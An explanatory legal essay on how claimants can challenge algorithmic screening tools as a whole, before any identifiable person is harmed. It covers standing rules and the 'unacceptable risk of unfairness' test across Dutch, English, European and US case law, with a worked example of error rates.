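# Challenging an algorithm as a whole before it harms any identifiable person

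## What it means to challenge a system instead of a decision

A system challenge is a legal claim that a rule, policy or tool is unlawful as a whole, rather than a claim about one decision it produced. Courts have long heard such claims about ordinary written policies. The subject has grown because public bodies now use algorithms for more of their work, including to help choose benefit claims for investigation, grade visa applications and look for wanted people in a crowd. Williams (2021), in *Rethinking Administrative Law for Algorithmic Decision Making*, counts even a decision tree on a piece of paper as an algorithm, along with machine-learning models, which build their own rules from data.

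A man whose council refuses him housing benefit after a computer marks his claim as suspicious has a specific decision to challenge. He can complain or ask the council to look again. He can also appeal to a tribunal, as the Public Law Project's *An introduction to judicial review* notes of welfare benefits. The tribunal will look at his circumstances, such as where he lives and what he earns, and at whether the council got its facts right. If he wins, he gets his money, but the tool continues to screen everybody else.

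Someone who sues over the tool has to argue that the council may not lawfully screen anybody this way, perhaps because the screening intrudes too far on private life, or because the council never checked whether it treats some groups worse than others. The claim could succeed even if the council was right to refuse one man his benefit. The evidence also changes, from one person's file to the text of the rules, the design of the software and its error rates over thousands of cases.

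The UK Supreme Court separated these two questions in *R (A) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2021), a case about police guidance on telling members of the public about a person's child sex offences. The court held that anyone whom the authorities have in fact treated unfairly can obtain redress, whether or not a policy caused the unfairness. Whether the policy itself is unlawful is a separate question with its own test.

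In Britain the usual route for a system challenge is judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's official guide, *Judicial review*, describes it as a challenge to the way a body reached its decision, rather than to the conclusion itself. In *AI and Public Law*, a lecture, the Supreme Court justice Lord Sales (2025) lists the errors that judges look for: an unfair procedure, an act beyond the body's legal powers, a decision outside the range of reasonable responses and, in some cases, a disproportionate decision. Judges normally work from written evidence and seldom hear witnesses. According to the Institute for Government's *Judicial review*, if the claimant wins, the court can declare the decision unlawful, quash it, or order the government to do or stop doing something. The public body may then take the same decision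 again if it does so lawfully, so it can bring back a tool after fixing the legal defects.

Abstract review is a court's examination of a law or system without the facts of an individual case. The judges read the rules and ask what they permit. A system challenge often takes this form, but a claimant may also challenge both a tool in general and its use in their own case.

### Three moments before there is a victim

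The earliest a claimant can challenge a system is before the authority adopts it, when there is only a draft or plan that ministers can still change. The difficulty with such a challenge arose in *R (Gill) v Cabinet Office* (2019), a High Court case that did not involve algorithms. A claimant acting for the Sikh Federation UK challenged a planned census order because the draft contained no Sikh tick-box under ethnicity. The government objected that the claim was premature and that the declaration he sought would not respect the separation of powers between Parliament and the courts.

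After adoption but before first use, the text is settled. The supplier may have tested the product, and the authority may have written down what it expects to happen. But the authority has not yet used the system on anyone, so every statement about its effects on real people is a prediction.

Once a system is running, it may already have wronged people whom no one can name. The two best-known rulings both concern systems at this stage. *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (Hague District Court, 2020) concerned a Dutch system that linked government files to find possible fraud. *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (Court of Appeal, 2020) concerned live facial recognition and was brought by a man who complained that police cameras had scanned him, not that they had misidentified him. Both rulings are therefore direct precedents for correcting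 a system in operation. They support stopping one before its launch only by extension, although the South Wales scheme was still a trial and the parties wanted guidance before any national rollout.

### A screening tool in numbers

Suppose an agency runs a tool over 100,000 benefit claimants, of whom 500 have committed fraud. The tool correctly flags 450 of the 500 (90%) and misses the other 50. It also wrongly flags 1,990 (2%) of the 99,500 claimants who have not committed fraud.

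| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Did not | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

Investigators receive 2,440 names, and 1,990 of them, about 82%, belong to people who have committed no fraud. These people are the false positives. The false positive rate, meaning the share of honest claimants whom the system flags, is only 2%. The percentages differ because the 82% is a share of all flagged claimants, while the 2% is a share of all honest claimants. Honest claimants outnumber fraudulent ones by 199 to 1, so even 2% of them is far more people than the system flags correctly, although it catches nearly all the fraudulent claimants.

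Williams sets out the standard terms for such results. Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 90%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here about 18%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the system classifies correctly, here almost 98%, though a tool that flagged nobody would score 99.5%. These figures are invented, but precision was also low in *Bridges*, where 208 of the 290 alerts put in evidence were false. An error rate in a judgment is unclear unless the reader knows its denominator. The Court of Appeal explained "false alarm rate" as "the percentage of incorrect matches identified by the software", which could describe either the 2% of non-targets who were flagged or the 82% of flags that were wrong.

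Many tools produce a score, and a person then chooses the decision threshold, the score above which the tool raises a flag. If the agency raised its threshold, the tool might flag 70% of the frauds and 0.4% of everyone else. It would then flag 350 frauds and 398 honest people, and miss 150 frauds instead of 50. Which setting is better depends on how bad it is to investigate an honest person compared with missing a fraud, and mathematics can't settle that. Whoever sets the threshold answers that question, knowingly or not. According to the Court of Appeal, manufacturers of facial recognition systems generally suggest a threshold, and most systems let the user change it.

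Before the tool runs, the agency could use good test data to estimate that it will wrongly flag roughly 1,990 people, but not to identify them. Even after the run, they are on the same list as the 450 people flagged correctly until somebody investigates. The legal problem is hard because the number of people wrongly flagged is nearly certain, but nobody knows who they are. A wrong flag is also not automatically unlawful. If a flag leads an official to check a file and close it, most of the 1,990 may lose nothing they would notice, but if it stops their payments, they may lose the money they need for rent.

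An overall rate can also hide a much higher rate in one group, which nobody could see from a single case either. Suppose 10,000 of the 99,500 honest claimants belong to an ethnic minority, and the tool wrongly flags 1,100 of them and 890 of the remaining 89,500. The total is still 1,990 and the overall rate is still 2%, but an honest member of the minority faces an 11% chance of a wrong flag, compared with about 1% for any other honest claimant.

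### Privacy, proportionality and impact assessments

Privacy challenges to such tools in Europe often rest on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds both the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Article 8 gives everyone a right to respect for private and family life, home and correspondence. The state may interfere with that right only if the interference is in accordance with the law and necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as public safety or the country's economic wellbeing. The Hague District Court explained that, to be in accordance with the law, an interference must have a legal basis clear enough for people to regulate their conduct by it.

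Article 8 also protects personal data, so a tool can interfere with people's rights even when it makes no mistake about them. In the screening example, the tool wrongly flags 1,990 people, but if it links tax and housing records, it interferes with the private lives of all 100,000. A claimant who relies on privacy may therefore be able to show that the tool affects her, rather than only a probability that it will wrongly flag her.

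Whether an interference is necessary depends largely on whether it is proportionate, meaning that its aim justifies it and it goes no further than it needs to. For the imaginary agency, judges would weigh the money it recovers from 450 frauds against the linked records and the needless investigations. If a tool that used half the data would catch nearly as many frauds, the larger tool would be hard to justify however much it recovers. The result also depends heavily on whose burdens the judges weigh. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal weighed the benefits of the technology against its impact on Mr Bridges, which it called minor.

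An impact assessment is a written study of a system's risks to people's data, equality or rights, made before an authority uses the system. European data protection law requires one where the processing of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The High Court's *R (Bridges) v CCSWP and SSHD* (2019), the first ruling in the facial recognition case, compared this obligation with the public sector equality duty, which requires British public bodies to have due regard to equality, including the need to eliminate discrimination. Both duties require authorities to consider possible adverse consequences in advance. This helps a claimant who has no victim to present, because a missing or defective assessment can be unlawful whatever the tool later does.

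### Why act early, and why judges hesitate

The argument for early review starts with the number of people an algorithm can affect. Sales observes that administrative law is based mainly on individual justice, while an algorithm can repeat one mistake quickly and widely. A caseworker who misreads a rule affects only her own cases. Williams points out that a tool may harm more people than officials would, even if it errs less often, because it makes so many more decisions.

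Many of those people will never find out. The Hague District Court noted that the Dutch legislation did not require the State to tell individuals that it had processed their data or filed a risk report about them. In the South Wales case, the Court of Appeal thought it reasonable to suppose that a large number of people did not know the cameras had captured their faces. If a challenge depends on a complaint from such people, it may never be brought. Those who do learn of a decision see only their own, and Sales accepts that bias in an opaque system can stay hidden until the system has produced enough decisions for a pattern to show. Proving bias from outcomes therefore means letting people be subjected to it first. Testing can partly avoid this. Williams argues that developers can measure bias in an automated system far better than anyone can measure it in a human official, and that this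 strengthens the duty to look for it.

But early review asks judges to rule on facts that do not exist yet. In *R (A)*, the UK Supreme Court feared that a more demanding standard for policies would have courts writing elaborate judgments about hypothetical cases when their resources should go to actual ones. That concern is valid, because how serious 1,990 wrong flags are depends on what officials do with them, and before launch a court would be guessing. The concern applies less to a measured error rate, which is a fact about the tool even if the next claimant is hypothetical.

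Judges are also wary of taking over the work of government. In the same judgment, the court said that a general power to review policies for an unacceptable risk of unfairness would be an unwarranted intrusion into the executive's role, and that courts are poorly equipped for the statistical exercise involved. Sales, who co-wrote that judgment, again urged caution about whole-system review in 2025, this time in relation to algorithms. The degree of restraint varies, however. The Hague District Court acknowledged that it owed restraint to the legislature but still tested the SyRI legislation fully against Article 8.

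Stopping a useful tool also has drawbacks. The agency in the example would lose its 450 correct flags along with the wrong ones, and Sales says automation can make decisions faster, cheaper and more consistent when it works well. Williams points out that the officials who would take over have hunches and prejudices of their own. The fair comparison is therefore between the tool and whatever would replace it. But a claimant can win without ending the tool's use. Sales suggests that courts devise orders that do justice between the parties and still give the authority time to repair a generally effective system. In *Bridges* the Court of Appeal granted a declaration, a formal statement of what was unlawful, which does not by itself order anyone to stop using a system.

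## Who may sue before anyone has been harmed

A claimant must show standing, a connection to the dispute, before a court will hear the claim. A man whose council refused him housing benefit has standing because he has lost money. Someone who objects to the council's screening tool before it has flagged anybody, or without knowing whether it has flagged her, cannot show a loss. Whether the challenge can go ahead anyway depends on the country, the legal ground and sometimes whether an organisation will sue in her place.

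### Groups and individuals in the SyRI case

Five organisations and two private individuals brought the Dutch claim. Before considering the legislation behind SyRI, a fraud-detection system, the Hague District Court had to decide whether each of them could sue. Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets an organisation go to court to protect other people's interests if its articles of association commit it to those interests. The judges also checked that each group really promoted the interests it named and that the claim served those interests. Four groups passed without having to identify anyone SyRI had flagged: the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists, a civil-rights platform, the campaign group Privacy First and an umbrella body for psychotherapists' practices.

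The State did object to the psychotherapists' body, arguing that SyRI could not process medical data and that the patients the body represented therefore had nothing at stake. The court replied that other data in the system, such as records about a person's return to work, might concern those patients, and that it did not require a more concrete interest.

The court was stricter with the two individuals, whom Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling* names as the authors Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari. In the Netherlands, a person suing for himself needs a sufficiently concrete and personal interest. Wieringa and Februari had serious concerns about SyRI but offered no facts that plausibly linked its data processing to their own lives. The court did not think it enough that the legislation could reach the data of everyone in its listed categories, or that judges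 could in principle review that legislation in the abstract.

A plausible case for a possible connection would have been enough to meet this requirement. Most of the completed projects had concentrated on particular neighbourhoods, and the projects launched since 2015 covered areas including parts of Rotterdam and Haarlem. A benefit claimant living in one of those areas could probably have sued.

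The fifth organisation, the National Client Participation Council, failed for a different reason. It had no legal personality, and no statute gave it the capacity to sue. The council is a statutory body through which people who use the benefit agencies are consulted on policy, and it was probably the claimant closest to the people SyRI screened. The State did not object to its claim, and the court accepted that it had an interest in the outcome.

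None of this changed the result, because the remaining groups won on privacy grounds and, according to Privacy First, the State did not appeal. Dutch law has since set stricter rules on governance and representativeness for organisations that sue under Article 3:305a, although judges can relax some of them for a group with an idealistic aim and little money at stake.

### Secret powers and potential victims

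Under Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, an individual who applies to the European Court of Human Rights must claim to be a victim of a violation. The court does not accept an *actio popularis*, a claim that a member of the public brings in the general interest, and it normally refuses to review a law in the abstract. Its main exception concerns secret surveillance and goes back to *Klass and Others v. Germany* (1978). German law allowed the authorities to monitor post and telephone calls, and the applicants could not say that anyone had monitored theirs. The court let them proceed because otherwise, it reasoned, a state could deprive people of their Article 8 rights by keeping them ignorant of the violation. It added that the threat of monitoring restricts free communication, so the law already interferes with the rights of everyone who uses the post or telephone.

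In some later rulings, applicants had to show a reasonable likelihood that the security services had collected information about them, while in others the existence of the law was enough. The European Court of Human Rights resolved this conflict in *Case of Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015). Zakharov, the editor-in-chief of a publishing company, complained that mobile operators had installed equipment through which the Russian authorities could intercept calls. The government answered that he was not suspected of any crime and had no proof that anyone had tapped his telephone.

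The court first asks whether the legislation could affect the applicant, either because he belongs to a group it targets or because it covers all users of a service. It then looks at the remedies in his country. If he has no effective remedy there for suspected surveillance, he does not have to show any risk that it happened to him. If he does have one, he must show that his personal situation puts him potentially at risk. Zakharov did not have to show this because the law covered every mobile user and Russia offered no effective remedy. The applicant's burden of proof therefore depends on how hard the state has made it to find out about surveillance and complain, as well as on how likely the harm is.

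In *Podchasov v. Russia*, a case about the messaging service Telegram, the European Court of Human Rights (2024) applied the same criteria to official access to stored data, since users cannot know whether anyone has looked at their data. This situation is similar to that of an agency searching its own databases and scoring the people in them.

The two Dutch authors might have done better under this test, since SyRI could reach very many people and did not notify them. But anyone could ask whether the register of risk reports contained a report about them, and Dutch interest groups could challenge the legislation in court. If those routes counted as effective remedies, the authors would have had to show that their personal situation put them at risk, which is close to what the court in The Hague required of them.

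A tool that is not yet in use is harder to challenge. In *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights distinguished people whom a general measure affects now from people whom it may affect later. People subject to a statute already in force that permits secret scoring could fall into the first group. For the second group, the court can in principle examine a violation only after it has happened. In highly exceptional circumstances, it will hear an applicant earlier if she has reasonable and convincing evidence that a violation will probably affect her personally. An error rate is unlikely to be enough, because any one honest claimant will most likely not be wrongly flagged. The privacy argument is stronger, because the tool will process her data whether or not it flags her. National courts can be more generous, as Germany's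 Federal Constitutional Court was in 2023 with complaints about police data analysis.

### Associations after KlimaSeniorinnen

In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, as in the SyRI admissibility ruling, the association could sue but the individuals could not. Four elderly women and a Swiss association complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. The court held that an individual must face an especially serious exposure to its effects and have a pressing need for individual protection, and the women did not meet that test. The court was worried that a looser rule would admit virtually anybody, because climate change affects everyone to some degree.

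An association can sue for the people affected if it meets three conditions. It must be lawfully established in the country or have standing to act there. Its statutory purpose must include defending the human rights of its members or of others affected. It must also be genuinely qualified to act for them and representative of them. It does not have to show that any of those people would qualify as victims themselves. The judges explained that such litigation is complex and expensive, and that people can sometimes defend their interests effectively only through an association.

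Much of this reasoning would suit a claim about an algorithm, but the court tied its ruling to climate change, stressing the urgency of the problem and the burden on future generations. ClientEarth's *Victim or not* compares the ruling with *Cannavacciuolo* (January 2025), a case about decades of illegal waste dumping in an Italian region of 2.9 million people. There, the same court heard the individuals but dismissed the associations' applications. Verfassungsblog (2026), a legal commentary site, finds a more flexible approach to the three conditions in the later *Greenpeace Nordic* judgment, but that was also a climate case. A privacy group therefore cannot count on being able to sue in Strasbourg over a screening tool. An affected individual has a better chance than the Swiss women had, because a tool that screens benefit claimants affects a limited group rather than the entire population.

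### The American demand for an injury

Article III of the United States Constitution limits federal courts to deciding "cases" and "controversies". Courts read this as requiring an injury that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The injury must also result from the defendant's conduct, and a ruling must be able to remedy it.

The leading case on what counts as "imminent" harm is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) decided five to four. Lawyers, human rights groups and media organisations sued on the day Congress enacted a new power to intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They said their work involved talking to the kind of people the government would target. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending", and that this one depended on five uncertain steps. The government would have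 to target the plaintiffs' contacts and use this power instead of another. A special court would have to approve the procedures, the interception would have to succeed, and the plaintiffs would have to be party to the intercepted communications.

If each step had an 80% chance, independently of the others, the chance of all five happening in any one attempt would be about 33%, but people whose work involves speaking to likely targets do so repeatedly. The dissenters thought the interception was as likely as most future events that common sense predicts, and that seems to me the better reading of the facts.

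The majority conceded in a footnote that the court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" instead of near-certainty. Its example was a case brought by farmers who feared that genetically engineered alfalfa would contaminate their crops. They had shown where the engineered seed was growing and that bees could carry pollen at least two to ten miles. A tested error rate is more like the evidence about the bees than like the five-step chain, at least if the agency is certain to screen the plaintiff. She would still have to persuade the court that a small chance of being wrongly flagged counts as a substantial risk.

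The plaintiffs in *Clapper* had also spent money to avoid interception, for instance by travelling to meet people in person. The court held that they could not create standing by paying to avoid a harm that was not certainly impending. It added that even if nobody else could sue, that would be no reason to find standing. It also noted that telecommunications providers could challenge the orders they received, and that some people against whom the government used the intercepted material could bring challenges too.

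The U.S. Supreme Court case *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) involved something closer to an algorithmic flag. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, compared consumers' names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It checked only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell to him. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people, and a jury awarded each of them more than $7,000.

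The Supreme Court held that only 1,853 of the class members had suffered a concrete harm. TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses, and the court compared that disclosure to defamation. The other 6,332 had the same kind of alert in their files, but TransUnion had not sent it to any potential creditor during the seven months the case covered. The majority compared these alerts to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer.

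Those 6,332 people also relied on the risk that TransUnion would send out the alert later. Whether a risk of future harm is enough to sue depends on the remedy. A person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk may ask for an injunction, because an injunction can still prevent the harm, but damages compensate for harm that has already occurred. The court gave the example of a woman driving home just ahead of a reckless driver, who can sue for damages if he hits her but not merely because he might have. The court left open whether distress at knowing about a risk could count as an injury, but there was no evidence that the 6,332 knew about the alerts.

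The court also thought the risk of disclosure too speculative on the evidence. That conclusion is harder to accept, because TransUnion had sent out reports on about 23% of the class in only seven months.

In January 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court was more receptive to an early claim. It held in *Bost v. Illinois* that a candidate may challenge the rules for counting votes in his own election without showing that they might cost him the seat, partly because the Court did not want judges predicting elections and thought that intervening after the count could do more damage. But a candidate is certain to be subject to the count, so the ruling does little for someone who doesn't know whether an agency will ever score her.

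### Sufficient interest in England

English law requires much less. Under section 31 of the Senior Courts Act 1981, a claimant for judicial review needs a "sufficient interest" in the matter but need not show an injury. Judges look at the importance of the issue, the claimant's expertise and whether anybody better placed is likely to sue. In 1994 the High Court let the World Development Movement, a campaign group, challenge British aid for a dam in Malaysia, and the group won. Lord Reed explained the principle in a Scottish planning case, *Walton v Scottish Ministers* (2012), saying that somebody must be able to challenge an unlawful act even if it affects everyone equally, which is almost the reverse of *Clapper*.

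The test does have limits. In 2022 the High Court heard a claim that ministers had ignored the public sector equality duty when making senior appointments during the pandemic. It accepted the Runnymede Trust, a race equality think tank, as a claimant but refused the Good Law Project, whose stated aims were so broad that they would have let it sue over almost any public decision.

The limits are tighter for privacy. Under section 7 of the Human Rights Act 1998, a claimant who relies on Article 8 must be a victim as the European Court of Human Rights defines the term, and the ordinary test of sufficient interest is not enough. An equality group could therefore challenge a screening tool on the ground that the agency never considered discrimination, but would need to find an affected person to argue that the same tool breaches privacy.

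### A score that nobody knows about

Suppose the benefits agency from the earlier example keeps its scores secret. The public knows the tool exists, but none of the 2,440 people it flagged know they were flagged.

| Court | Who could probably sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch civil courts | A privacy or civil-rights group | Meeting the newer rules on governance and representativeness |
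| English High Court, equality duty | A group with relevant expertise | Showing that it is a suitable claimant |
| English High Court, Article 8 | A benefit claimant whom the tool may have scored | Showing that she is a potential victim |
| European Court of Human Rights | The same benefit claimant, after trying the national courts | Persuading the judges to treat secret scoring like secret surveillance |
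| US federal courts | Perhaps nobody | A score that stays inside the agency may not be an injury |

In the United States, the person would have an injury if the agency passed a damaging score to an outside body or stopped a payment because of it, but she would still need to discover that the score had caused the injury. State courts may offer another route. BCLP's *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, a law firm's note, predicts that some claims without a concrete injury will move there because some states have looser standing rules. If the agency hid the tool as well as the scores, even the Dutch and English rules would help little, since no group would know what to challenge.

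Defenders of strict standing say that it keeps judges out of politics and gives them real facts to work with. But it is not a good way to filter out weak claims. In *Klass*, the court accepted that the applicants could sue, then ruled against them because it found the German safeguards adequate. It let Zakharov sue on similar grounds, and he won. The court could therefore tell a weak claim from a strong one after hearing both. England has a separate filter for weak claims, since a judge must give permission for a judicial review and refuses it if the case is not arguable.

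The American rule separates people largely by luck. In *TransUnion*, the court assumed that the company had broken the law in all 8,185 cases. The difference between the two groups was whether a business had happened to receive a person's report during those seven months. That distinction is defensible for damages, since someone who has lost nothing needs no compensation, but it is a poor way to decide who may ask a court to stop the practice. The court's allowance for injunctions helps only people who know enough to show that they are at risk. In *Clapper*, the court could point to a special court and the telecommunications providers as some check on the surveillance, but a benefits agency that scores people in secret may face no similar check.

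The Dutch rule depends more on organised groups than on luck. It worked in SyRI because several established groups cared about privacy and could pay for a long case. People whose problem interests no such group would have to meet the test that the two authors failed.

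## How much risk of unfairness makes a system unlawful

A claimant with standing must still show that the system itself is unlawful, and any system that handles thousands of cases will get some wrong. From 2004, English judges asked whether a system carried an unacceptable risk of unfairness. In 2021 the Supreme Court rejected that test for government policies and told judges to look at what a policy requires officials to do. The leading cases concern asylum seekers, sex offenders and tribunal fees, not software, but anyone who challenges a screening tool in England has to argue from them.

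### The test of unacceptable risk

The test comes from *R (Refugee Legal Centre) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), a challenge to a Home Office pilot scheme for deciding asylum claims quickly at Harmondsworth Removal Centre. The claimant argued that the speed made the scheme unfair. Lord Justice Sedley, giving the Court of Appeal's judgment, accepted that "no system can be risk-free" but said the government had to reduce the risk of unfairness to an acceptable minimum. He said people could go to court after officials had treated them unfairly, but a court could also step in beforehand if the claimant proved a risk that lay in the system itself and went beyond the occasional bad interview or decision.

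To decide how much risk was acceptable, the court weighed what the individual stood to lose, how much extra safeguards would help, and how much they would burden the administration. It did not give these equal weight, because a mistaken asylum decision can be disastrous and administrative convenience cannot justify unfairness. The claimant still lost, because the judges held that the scheme, considered "in the round", could run without an unacceptable risk of unfairness as long as officials applied the timetable flexibly. They were worried that officials might apply it rigidly, but thought clear written instructions would be enough to prevent that.

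Ten years later, in *Tabbakh*, a case about licence conditions for a released prisoner, the same court took this outcome as a sign that judges should be slow to call a system inherently unfair. Meanwhile, courts extended the test from unfairness to unlawful decisions of any kind. Paul Daly's *Firming Up Judicial Review of Soft Law* quotes a 2011 High Court ruling that a policy could be unlawful because of an unacceptable risk of unlawful decisions, even if officials could in principle apply it lawfully. The wording of the test also varied. *Systemic Challenges*, a set of barristers' slides from 39 Essex Chambers, includes one judgment in which the test was an "inherent likelihood" of a breach and another in which it was a real risk of unfairness in "more than a minimal number" of cases. None of these phrases specifies what error rate an authority may tolerate.

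### Seven working days to prepare an appeal

A claimant succeeded under the test in the Court of Appeal's *The Lord Chancellor v Detention Action* (2015). Detention Action, a charity that supports people in immigration detention, challenged the procedural rules for asylum appeals by people whom the Home Office was detaining. A committee had written the rules under an Act of Parliament that required it to aim for a tribunal system that was fair as well as quick. The government's barrister drew six propositions from the earlier cases, and the court accepted them:

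1. Judges must look at the full run of cases that go through the system.
2. A claimant must show more than the possibility of aberrant decisions and unfairness in individual cases.
3. The unfairness must be inherent in the system.
4. The threshold for showing this is high.
5. The core question is whether the system can react in a way that ensures fairness. If the complaint is about tight time limits, the question is whether there is enough flexibility.
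6. It is for the courts to decide whether the system respects the irreducible minimum of fairness.

On the fourth proposition, the court cautioned that although the threshold is high in most contexts, asylum appeals demand the highest standards of fairness.

| Stage | Fast track | Ordinary rules |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum seeker files an appeal | 2 working days | 14 days |
| Home Office supplies its documents | 2 working days | 28 days |
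| Tribunal hears the appeal | 3 working days | No fixed limit |
| Tribunal gives its decision | 2 working days | No fixed limit |
| Loser asks for permission to appeal again | 3 working days | 14 days |

The first three stages left about seven working days between the refusal and the hearing. Many asylum seekers lose because an official does not believe them, so on appeal they need evidence to support their account, sometimes from the country they fled. Sonal Ghelani, the charity's solicitor, said that in that time a lawyer had to take the client's instructions on the refusal letter, write a statement and check it with the client, have documents translated, find an expert and obtain legal aid to pay for the report. The lawyer also had to check whether the detention was lawful and, if applying for bail, find an address and people willing to act as sureties. Another solicitor, Mr Blakely, said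 that staff brought detainees to court only about 45 minutes before the hearing. A barrister meeting the client for the first time had to take instructions through glass, in a room with other lawyers and their clients.

The High Court's *Detention Action v First-Tier Tribunal (Immigration and Asylum Chamber) & Ors* (2015), the ruling under appeal, describes other evidence, including hearings that a University of Exeter researcher watched over two weeks and the difficulties of appellants who had no lawyer. The judge also had the rule-making committee's own minutes, which record that a subgroup had "grave doubts" that keeping the fast track was compatible with the duty to make fair rules. Participants drew different conclusions from the same statistic. Judges were adjourning 23% of fast-track cases, which one member thought unacceptably high. Another participant replied that the tribunal was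 dealing with the remaining 77% within the time limits, and a third said the adjournments proved that judicial oversight was working.

The government relied mainly on a rule that required the tribunal to move a case out of the fast track if it could not decide the case justly in the time allowed. The Court of Appeal found this safeguard too weak. A lawyer who had not had time to make inquiries could not easily show that more time would produce anything useful. In practice he could ask for a transfer only at the appeal hearing, where he had to point out every gap in his client's evidence and then, if the judge refused, argue that the client should win despite those gaps. Judges would also be reluctant to postpone a hearing when everybody had arrived. The court concluded that a significant number of appellants would inevitably be denied a fair hearing.

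No one had measured that number, so the court inferred it from the timetable, the tasks and the obstacles to getting more time. Such evidence works well for a system whose steps are visible, and the charity could have gathered most of it before the first appeal. This reasoning would be harder to apply to a tool whose errors come from patterns in data, because a list of its steps would not show how often it goes wrong.

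Winning such a case does not undo the decisions already made. In 2017 the High Court also found an earlier version of the fast-track rules unfair, and a trafficking victim known as TN argued that the tribunal's decision in her case must therefore be set aside. According to Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules that Tribunal decision made under inherently unfair procedure rules* (2021), thousands of decisions depended on the outcome. The Supreme Court ruled against her. As Garden Court Chambers' *Asylum appeals determined under ultra vires detained fast track procedure rules* explains, a person must show that her own appeal was unfair on its facts.

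### From risks to instructions

The claimant in *R (A)*, the 2021 case about police disclosures, was a convicted child sex offender. After he won an earlier case, the government added a paragraph to its guidance reminding police to consider whether to hear from a person before disclosing his record. He argued that the guidance still did not explain when the law required police to hear from the person, and that this created an unacceptable risk of unfairness.

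The UK Supreme Court rejected both the argument and the test behind it. It returned to the test in *Gillick*, a 1985 House of Lords case about official advice to doctors on contraception for girls under 16. Under that test, a policy is unlawful if it authorises or encourages the people who follow it to act unlawfully. A judge compares the policy with the legal rule and asks whether an official who followed the policy would break the law. The lawyer Autumn Ellis, in an article excerpted by the Inner Temple Library (2022), writes that the court distinguished policies that authorise unlawful decisions from those that are merely capable of leading to them.

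A policy can fail this test in three ways. First, it may misstate the law in a way that will lead officials to breach their duty, as when a manual allows caseworkers to stop a benefit without the required notice. Second, an authority that has a duty to give accurate legal advice may get the law wrong or leave out something essential. Third, an authority with no such duty may choose to give a full account of the law, but give a misleading one. The police guidance did none of these things, because it directed officers to the right question, even though it left the finer points to them.

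The court reasoned in part that public bodies usually have no duty to publish a policy, so they can hardly have a duty to publish one that prevents every mistake. A stricter standard might discourage them from writing guidance, or make them pay lawyers to make it as detailed as a textbook. The judges were reluctant to do statistics, and they also objected that the old test had no criterion for deciding when a risk becomes unacceptable.

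The court kept the idea of an inherently unfair system but brought it under *Gillick*. The question is now whether officials can operate the policy lawfully, or whether its requirements make it clear at the outset that they will deal with "a material and identifiable number of cases" unlawfully. "Identifiable" is ambiguous. It could mean a recognisable type of case, such as all those involving people who do not speak English, or a number that somebody can estimate in advance. The second reading would help a claimant with good test data, but it is hard to reconcile with the court's dislike of statistics. The word cannot sensibly require the claimant to name the people affected, because the court was describing unlawfulness that is clear before any case arises.

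The ruling has limits. The court did not need to decide whether a different approach might apply to legislative rules, and legislation not yet in force has its own test. So do cases under Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. In those cases, a significant risk can be enough. In 2023, for example, the Supreme Court held that the government could not lawfully send asylum seekers to Rwanda because they would face a real risk of ill-treatment through return to the countries they had fled. The third exception is access to justice, which helps to explain why the result in *Detention Action* can stand. The fast-track rules governed access to a tribunal, and Parliament had expressly required them to be fair.

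### Judging a young person's age by appearance

BF, an Eritrean asylum seeker, arrived in Britain in 2014 and said he was 16. A chief immigration officer thought he looked to be in his mid-twenties, and in Italy he had given a date of birth that made him 26. The Home Office detained him as an adult. In two formal assessments, social workers agreed that he was an adult, but a third assessment found that he had been telling the truth.

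Officers had relied on a policy known as criterion C. If a young person had no documents or other credible evidence of age, they could treat him as an adult when his appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggested that he was "significantly over 18" and a second, more senior officer agreed. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health had warned that age assessment could be wrong by as much as five years in either direction, and no medical test could settle a person's age. By the time the case reached the higher courts, it was unlawful to detain a child in this way even if officers reasonably believed he was an adult. Every such mistake therefore broke the law, which made BF's a strong case for the old test.

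In *BF (Eritrea) v SSHD* (2019), the Court of Appeal asked whether the terms of the policy created a real risk that officers would detain "a more than minimal number of children". Lord Justice Underhill accepted that some misjudgments were unavoidable and that officers had to make some quick decision on appearance, but he objected that the policy did not tell them how unreliable such decisions were. An officer could reasonably consider someone who looked 20 to be significantly over 18, although an 18-year-old might look 23. Underhill compared the solution to the "challenge 25" rule in shops, where staff ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification to avoid selling alcohol to anyone under 18. He said the guidance had to give officers a range, but left the choice of age to the government.

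The claimant also relied on statistics. Later assessments found that 63 of 276 young people (23%) whom officers had initially treated as adults were children. Underhill noted that only some of the 276 had a second assessment, probably those in whose cases a mistake was most likely. The figures therefore showed that mistakes were numerous, but not how common they were among everyone the officers had assessed. He gave the figures limited weight and said he would have reached the same conclusion without them. Lord Justice Simon agreed about the original policy but thought that detailed new guidance on appearance and demeanour deserved more credit.

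The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision in *R (on the application of BF (Eritrea)) v Secretary of State* (2021). It held that the policy required officers to treat people as children or adults according to which they believed them to be, and that this did not contradict the law. Officers might get the facts wrong, but anyone under a legal duty may misunderstand or breach it, and the remedy is to go to court. If ministers had a duty to issue guidance that removed this uncertainty, they would have to elaborate on Parliament's legislation, and judges would have to decide whether they had done so well enough.

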